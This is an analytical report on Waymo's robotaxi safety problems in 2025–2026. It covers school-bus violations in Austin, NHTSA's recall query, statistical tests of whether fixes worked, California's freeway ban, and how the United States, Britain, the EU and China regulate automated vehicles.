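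The district's demand covered more than eight hours of every school day. A narrower restriction could have kept the cars off streets with scheduled bus stops when buses were due, and the district knows where its buses stop. Koopman accuses Waymo of putting operations ahead of safety, and the criticism is fair because the company had this option.

In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two of its cars. The test was sensible, but Waymo ran it only after the rollout. Hafezizadeh said two or three more violations followed.

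By mid-January, Austin's total was 24. The five new violations apparently all came after Waymo had updated every car. That period included about five and a half school weeks, excluding holidays, so at the earlier average of 1.5 a week there would have been about eight violations. Even if the fix had done nothing, there would be nearly a one in five chance of seeing five or fewer. The problem therefore continued, but five violations are too few to show whether the rate fell.

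The comparison with human drivers is also hard to check. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, or about 1,100 in five and a half school weeks. Waymo's five passes in that period were about 0.5 percent of the total. Its cars did better than other drivers only if they made up more than 0.5 percent of the vehicles that encountered stopped buses, but that share is not public.

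### A wrong answer from remote assistance

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of the January violations, which had a very different cause from the one in the recall filing. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus loading students on East Oltorf Street, then passed it. The bus faced the car from the other side of the road, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out.

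The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved.

The fix in the recall would not have prevented this, because there is no sign that the car's software had classified the car as blocking the bus. The car stopped correctly, but its software could not classify the signals with confidence, and a person then gave it the wrong answer. A safer design would keep the car stopped unless its own sensors also indicated that the signals were off. This would cause a few needless waits at school buses, a small drawback compared with the risk of hitting a child.

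The NTSB is investigating this event and similar ones in Austin, including one on January 14 that involved a bus on a special-needs route (investigation HWY26FH007). It had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary report in March.

### The recall query

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed PE25013 and opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a remedy was adequate. Opening one does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed, but it can lead the agency to demand a new or wider recall. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

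NHTSA's statement is less damaging than it sounds if the later incidents were spread over the whole year. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the fix, and about 35 school weeks then passed before the query opened. If there were ten incidents a week before the fix and three a week afterwards, there would be 90 before and 105 after. Most incidents would then have come after the fix, even though it cut the weekly rate by 70 percent.

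But Waymo's reply makes this explanation less likely. If the incidents stopped when the citations did, nearly all the later ones happened between November 17 and the end of March, about 15 school weeks. They could outnumber the earlier ones only if the weekly rate was at least 60 percent of its level in the nine weeks before the fix. The November update would then have reduced weekly incidents by no more than about 40 percent, though fleet growth could hide some of its effect.

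Unlike NHTSA's count, Austin's public figures show fewer violations after the fix, with 19 before Waymo finished the rollout and five in the two months after. NHTSA must have counted incidents missing from Austin's total, such as later ones or those in other cities. The agency marked its total as confidential and listed only eight Austin citations, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on NHTSA's filing. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how the rate changed.

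### Why incidents continued

The best-supported explanation is that the later incidents had other causes. In the January 12 case, the car sent a query about the bus's signals and received a wrong answer. Hafezizadeh also said that some cars passed a bus without stopping at all, which a fault that made waiting cars move off would not explain. At a Senate hearing, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was working with the district to collect data on different lighting patterns, according to thevergetoday's *Waymo school bus austin safety robotaxi*. That would be an odd priority if the only fault were in prediction, and it suggests that the cars sometimes had trouble recognising a bus's signals, a perception failure that the November update may not have addressed.

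Waymo may also have misdiagnosed the original fault or fixed it only partly. The fix was incomplete if the logs show that cars with the new software still moved off because the software had classified them as blocking a bus. If that classification no longer appears in the logs, the fix worked and something else caused the later incidents.

More driving could also have kept the number of incidents up. Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week when NHTSA opened its investigation and nearly four million in spring 2026. If they encountered twice as many stopped buses, a fix that halved the failure rate would have left the weekly count unchanged. The number of incidents per encounter would show whether the failure rate fell.

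Finally, people may have become better at finding violations. Austin did not check its video for Waymo's cars until the Atlanta case, and Waymo probably reviewed its own records more closely after NHTSA began asking questions. Waymo could separate better detection from worse driving by running the same automated search for illegal passes on its records from before and after the fix.

On December 3, NHTSA sent Waymo *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which covers most of the data needed to test these explanations. NHTSA asked how many stopped school buses each car had encountered, exactly which software version was running in each incident, and how Waymo had learned of the incident. It also asked for video of any remote assistance and a reconstruction of the car's planned path alongside its predictions for other road users. With complete answers, NHTSA could work out how much each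 explanation contributed.

### How many clean encounters are enough

Waymo's claim of no citations since March, if accurate, is good evidence of an improvement. About 20 school weeks passed between the end of March and early November. At the old average of 1.5 violations a week, Austin's cameras would have recorded about 30. A drop to zero could hardly be chance. But it does not show that the November update worked, because it could also reflect one of the later fixes that Peña mentioned at the Senate hearing, or cars that now avoid school buses.

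The number of failure-free encounters needed depends on the failure rate Waymo wants to rule out. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate of one in 2,000 with 95 percent confidence takes about 6,000 such encounters. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week across the country. The table uses an assumed figure of 3,000 encounters a week with stopped buses that have their signals on.

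| Failure rate to rule out | Encounters needed with no failures | School weeks | Encounters needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 | 2 | 9,500 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | 20 | 95,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 | 200 | 950,000 |

At 3,000 encounters a week, the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault over about nine weeks would imply a failure rate of at least one in 2,250 encounters. Waymo could show within a few weeks that its cars were doing better than that, but showing a tenfold improvement would take about half a school year, and a hundredfold improvement more than five school years.

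Twenty weeks without a citation are much weaker evidence than twenty weeks without a failure, which would support a failure rate below one in 20,000. Many districts have no cameras on their buses, so a car that passes one of those buses may never be cited. If only one failure in five led to a citation, twenty weeks without a citation would rule out only failure rates above one in 4,000.

Not every encounter tests the fix, either. The original fault appeared only when a car concluded that it was blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. If that question arises in one encounter out of ten, only 6,000 of 60,000 clean encounters test the fix. Waymo can gather such cases faster by searching its recordings for them and replaying them in simulation. It would need to repeat this whenever it changed its prediction software, because such a change caused the original fault.

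## Who can restrict a robotaxi, and on what grounds

Governments can control robotaxis by requiring permission before they carry passengers, imposing duties while they operate, and restricting them after a failure. California does all three, but US federal law does not require approval of a robotaxi's driving ability before it carries passengers. The California DMV took Waymo's cars off the freeway by changing the company's permit. Waymo's November recall, eight days later, put the closed-lane fault on the federal record but did not itself take any cars off the freeway.

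### Why there is no federal driving test

Under a 1966 law, NHTSA writes safety standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and manufacturers certify that their vehicles comply. Once a model is on sale, NHTSA tests samples, investigates defects and can order recalls, but it does not approve models beforehand. This arrangement made sense when every car had a human driver, because the states tested and licensed the drivers. An automated driving system is vehicle equipment that also does the driver's job, and no federal standard requires it to recognise a closed lane or an officer's hand signal.

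Self-certification works well for brakes because the standard sets a stopping distance, and NHTSA can buy a car and test whether it complies. It works poorly for perception because no standard exists to certify against, and NHTSA mostly learns of a weakness after it has caused trouble on a public road. The advantage is that a company can correct its software quickly, without waiting for federal approval of each version.

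California requires a company to apply for permission before its cars drive themselves on public roads. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* prohibits such driving except as its rules allow.

### What California requires before deployment

A company starts by testing with a driver, moves on to testing without one, and then applies for a deployment permit. According to a California Assembly paper, 36 companies hold permits to test with a driver, six have received permits to test without one, and three have received permits to deploy without one. Cruise, one of the three, lost its driverless permits after the October 2023 crash.

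Rules California adopted in April 2026 require 50,000 miles of testing at each stage, according to the California DMV. Waymo's fleet drives that far in about two hours. At the human injury-crash rate in Waymo's benchmark, a driver would have an 83 percent chance of completing 50,000 miles without one. Even a car three times as dangerous would succeed more than half the time, so the mileage requirement can screen out only very bad systems.

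In its application, the company must also describe its safety case and supporting evidence, and hand over a year of records on crashes, hard braking and immobilized cars. It must certify that its ADS can detect and respond to road situations as traffic law requires. The DMV approves the application only if the company's testing convinces the department that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Inside Global Tech notes that this gives the DMV considerable discretion. It also notes that the DMV rejected complaints that its definition of a safety case was broader than the industry standard, UL 4600.

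California's DMV rules do not require anyone outside the company to test a robotaxi's perception. The company certifies its own results, whereas a teenager applying for a California driving licence has to pass an eye test and a road test given by the state. The DMV may consult outside experts about the company's safety case.

The approval rules also put tighter limits on where and when a car drives than on how well it perceives its surroundings. A company needs a new approval, which requires at least 25,000 more test miles, to add a type of road, a new area or different hours, or to raise the car's top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. Software updates are not on the list of changes that need approval, although they can alter a car's driving far more than an extra hour of service can.

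Even 25,000 miles on a new type of road may reveal little about rare hazards. If a car passed one closed freeway lane every 1,000 miles (an invented figure), it would meet 25 closures. Even if it handled all of them correctly, by the rule of three that would rule out only failure rates above about 12 percent.

To carry paying passengers, a company needs authorisation from the CPUC as well as a deployment permit, as the California DMV (2021) explained when it issued the first permits to Cruise and Waymo. The CPUC reviews how the company protects its riders after the DMV has judged the driving. In November 2025, the DMV approved a larger operating domain for Waymo, including San Diego and Sacramento. Waymo then used *Advice Letter 0004* to ask the CPUC to approve an updated passenger safety plan.

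### Duties once the cars are in service

Some of the duties California places on robotaxi companies can help when perception fails. A company must certify that it continually updates its maps as the streets change, using reliable public information where appropriate. A road agency's closure schedule seems an obvious example. Since July 2026, emergency officials have been able to send a company a geofence, an electronic boundary around an incident. The company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes.

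A geofence gives the car information that its sensors might miss. But at 65 miles an hour on a freeway, a car covers more than two miles in two minutes, so it could reach debris or a crash before the instruction arrives. Officials also have to set up the system with each company beforehand. Keeping cars out of one area can also move the problem to the next. San Francisco had a geofence for the Fourth of July fireworks, but robotaxis still stalled in the surrounding traffic, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*.

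The DMV describes police notices of noncompliance, which also began in July, as a way to cite companies for moving violations. According to Wheelfront, the notices carry no fine. They are useful mainly because they can lead to questions from the DMV, which can suspend the permit of a company that does not answer. Losing access to a road would matter far more to a company the size of Waymo than a traffic fine would.

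### The freeway order of November 11

On November 11, 2026, the DMV restricted Waymo's deployment permit, barring its driverless cars from all California freeways. The agency found that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones. The order became public on November 17 (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

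The DMV cited the three cars that entered a closure near Burlingame on November 5, the car that tried to pass a Highway Patrol traffic break the next day, and similar incidents on May 18. The November cases were worse because Waymo had supposedly fixed the problem. During its pause from May to July, the company upgraded the software and ran simulations and tests, and it promised to monitor the return closely, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*. Waymo then extended freeway service to Austin in September.

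According to CBS News, the DMV mentioned a "prior restriction" on Waymo. This may have been a separate order from the department or Waymo's own pause, which Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) describes as voluntary. The difference matters for judging the DMV, because if it had formally restricted Waymo, it had also decided at some point that the fix was good enough. If it had not, Waymo alone decided when to return.

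Waymo replied that the encounters on U.S. Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions. Its statement did not mention the traffic break. Potter reports that the company also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That is hard to accept, because Waymo's own recall filing lists 11 closed-lane incidents in less than six weeks.

The DMV was concerned with the danger to road workers, who could be badly hurt the first time a car failed to stop. This is close to Koopman's argument that a good average cannot excuse a substantial extra risk to one group. Waymo's low crash rate does little to answer the DMV, since the company's main comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. The DMV also did not base its finding on a crash count. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes recorded in California by November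 19, but that mostly reflects how much Waymo drives.

### What Waymo may still do

Waymo's cars still carry passengers on California's surface streets. On the day of the order, the company also suspended commercial freeway rides everywhere else, Kelety reports. Together with the California ban, this ended freeway rides in all five areas that had them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The DMV has no power outside California, so Waymo itself chose to stop in the other states. That was sensible, because a car that misreads cones in Burlingame will probably misread them in Phoenix.

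The order covers testing as well as passenger service, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo says it is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Engadget reports that it may do so outside California. The DMV's wording applies to driverless vehicles, so it is unclear whether supervised tests may also continue inside the state.

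To return, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. It can submit data on how it has corrected the deficiencies, and the DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. The rules set no pass mark and do not require an independent test. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 closures, Waymo would need them to handle about 3,000 in a row without a mistake. It could reach that number sooner by adding simulated closures, but only if the simulator reproduces cones and flashing lights as the real sensors would record them.

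In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, hoped that the ban would be a "minor blip" because Waymo had already updated its software. Waymo had made the update for officers' hand signals, but The Straits Times reported that the company was still working on the remedy for closed lanes when it announced the two recalls on November 20. Hawkins also explained that freeways are harder because remote assistance helps less at high speed. A car at 70 miles an hour travels about 310 metres during a ten-second wait for an answer. The ban was still in force in early December.

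### When the DMV can act at once

California's rules allow the DMV to restrict or suspend a permit in two ways.

| | With 30 days' notice | Immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds include | Unreasonable risk of injury; misleading information; failure to answer the DMV's questions | An imminent hazard; misrepresented safety information; an open federal recall of the ADS |
| Hearing | Before the order takes effect, if the company asks within ten days | Within 21 days of a request, while the order stays in force |

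The DMV's finding against Waymo matches the "imminent hazard" ground, which does not require that anyone has been hurt. The rules also let the department impose a milder restriction by reducing the number of cars, limiting their hours or requiring a person on board. Much freeway construction takes place at night, so a night-time ban would have protected many road workers and kept most daytime trips. But it would not have covered closures after crashes or the traffic break, and Waymo's first attempt at a fix had just failed. A full freeway ban was therefore reasonable, at least until Waymo could explain why the fix had failed.

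The provision on open recalls gives the DMV a much broader power. Waymo's closed-lane recall covers all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles and has no finished remedy, so the DMV could apparently suspend all of those operating in California, including on city streets. Suspending them all would be a poor use of the power because the fault concerns freeways. It would also discourage prompt recalls. A company that reports a defect before it has a fix risks immediate suspension, while one that installs the fix first and files afterwards, as Waymo did for hand signals, largely avoids that risk. The DMV can limit this incentive to delay reporting by restricting only the driving that the defect affects.

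### Proposals in Congress

In 2017 the US House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have barred states from regulating the performance of automated cars, but it never became law. A 2026 bill with the same name would require companies to prepare a safety case. Its effect on perception would depend on whether NHTSA could review and reject a weak safety case, which would give the United States something close to a federal permit. If companies only had to write the document and keep it on file, the bill would add little to what Waymo already does.

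If Congress took away the states' power over robotaxi performance before NHTSA had its own standard, no regulator could restrict a company's permit as the DMV did on November 11, because NHTSA can seek a recall but does not issue permits. Supporters of a single national standard argue that a company should not have to satisfy 50 different states, which is a fair concern, since pedestrians are no harder to detect in one state than in another.

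The 2026 bill would also raise the number of vehicles NHTSA can exempt from equipment standards from 2,500 a year per manufacturer to 90,000, about 20 times Waymo's driverless fleet. These exemptions matter for cars built without steering wheels or pedals, but they do not certify that a car can perceive its surroundings. A higher limit would mainly allow cars with untested weaknesses onto more streets before anyone discovered the problems.

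Truckers and unions oppose looser rules most strongly for heavy vehicles. The federal agency for commercial trucks recently allowed driverless trucks to use warning beacons on the cab when they stop on a highway shoulder. Todd Spencer, president of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, told Land Line that relaxing standards for an industry that resists transparency "should alarm all highway users". The exemption is narrow, though, and a truck with nobody aboard needs some way to warn other drivers. The Teamsters union is suing California's DMV to repeal the rules that allow driverless heavy trucks in the state, arguing that the rulemaking process was flawed and that the dangers seen in Waymo's cars would be far worse in a truck up to 16 times heavier (Teamsters, 2026).

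A narrower bill from Representative Kevin Mullin, whose district lies south of San Francisco, would set national standards for how companies communicate with first responders and local officials, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026). Pho (2026) writes in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* that the standards would, "on paper", keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews. Better communication would help remove a stuck car sooner, but the car would still have to recognise a fire scene to avoid getting stuck there.

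### "Prove it before you deploy it"

San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, who took office as a supporter of Waymo, wants companies to demonstrate more before they expand. In July 2026, after the fireworks and the earlier power cut, he wrote to California's transportation secretary with the demand "Prove it before you deploy it". According to News Anyway's *San Francisco AV Regulations* (2026), he wants companies to show that they can clear disabled cars from traffic lanes quickly, reroute during emergencies, share live data with local agencies, and pass tests of how they handle surges in traffic and demand.

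He asked for these because of what happened on the Fourth of July. Some robotaxis reportedly ran out of battery power, and tow trucks stuck in the same traffic took three or four hours to remove some of them. Waymo answered that it had successfully served big events such as World Cup games, according to SFist's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026). But success at several events does not show what happens when the mobile network, the streets and the remote staff are overloaded at the same time.

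Lurie's tests would mostly measure how a company manages its fleet, not how well its cars perceive their surroundings. They would still limit the harm from perception failures, since a car that misreads a scene causes less trouble if someone can move it within minutes. The hardest part is staging a realistic test, because no company can hire 100,000 people to fill a waterfront. A regulator could instead let a company bring a few cars to one event and allow more at the next if those cars perform well. The DMV can already cap a fleet in a particular area, so this would not need a new law.

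California's cities have little direct control over robotaxis. A company must notify a city of its planned roads, hours and starting date, but the state rules do not require the city's consent. San Diego's council has therefore had to call for safeguards (Trevellyan 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*), and the region's transit board voted to oppose Waymo's expansion unless there is local oversight. Luiza Hatlestad, a climate campaigner there, argues for local powers and a fee on miles driven without passengers. She also objects that Waymo has redacted from its CPUC reports where its cars stop away from the kerb and for how long.

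Separate permits from every city would be a bad way to regulate perception. Few cities could evaluate a detector, and a ride across the Bay Area can pass through several cities. Cities know where their fire stations, parades and school routes are, so the state could give them a formal right to request local restrictions and require the DMV to explain its decisions. Cities would also need the stoppage data that Waymo withholds.

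### Britain, the European Union and China

Other governments rely more on approval before release.

| Place | Who gives permission | Does anyone outside the company test perception before release? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Nobody; manufacturers certify their equipment | No |
| California | The DMV for driving and the CPUC for paid rides | Not required |
| Britain | The government, under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | It may, depending on detailed rules planned for 2027 |
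| European Union | A national approval authority | Yes, as part of tests of the whole car |
| China | Mainly local authorities | Yes, in closed-course tests by an outside body |

British law aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than the average driver. The standard also covers caution before an emergency, which Waymo's simulated reference driver does not. For example, a careful and competent driver would slow down beside double-parked cars outside a school and would stay out of a coned-off lane even if it were empty. But "careful and competent" is a legal description that someone still has to turn into tests with a pass mark.

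In the European Union, the approval authority works with a technical service, a specialist body that checks the company's documents and tests the vehicle on a track and on roads. These tests check perception, because a car that fails to detect a dummy pedestrian will not brake for it. The company has to submit software changes that affect the approval to the authority, which avoids a gap in California's rules but can delay a safety fix.

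China's national guidelines for road trials include track tests of whether a car recognises signs, signals and pedestrians. These tests examine one car at a time, so they are poorly suited to predicting a failure that stops many cars together, as in the Wuhan stoppage of 2026. They also cover too few scenes to show that failures are rare. Fifty runs past a staged lane closure without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 6 percent. A single failure would be much more informative, and a regulator can look for one with only a track, some cones and a person in uniform.
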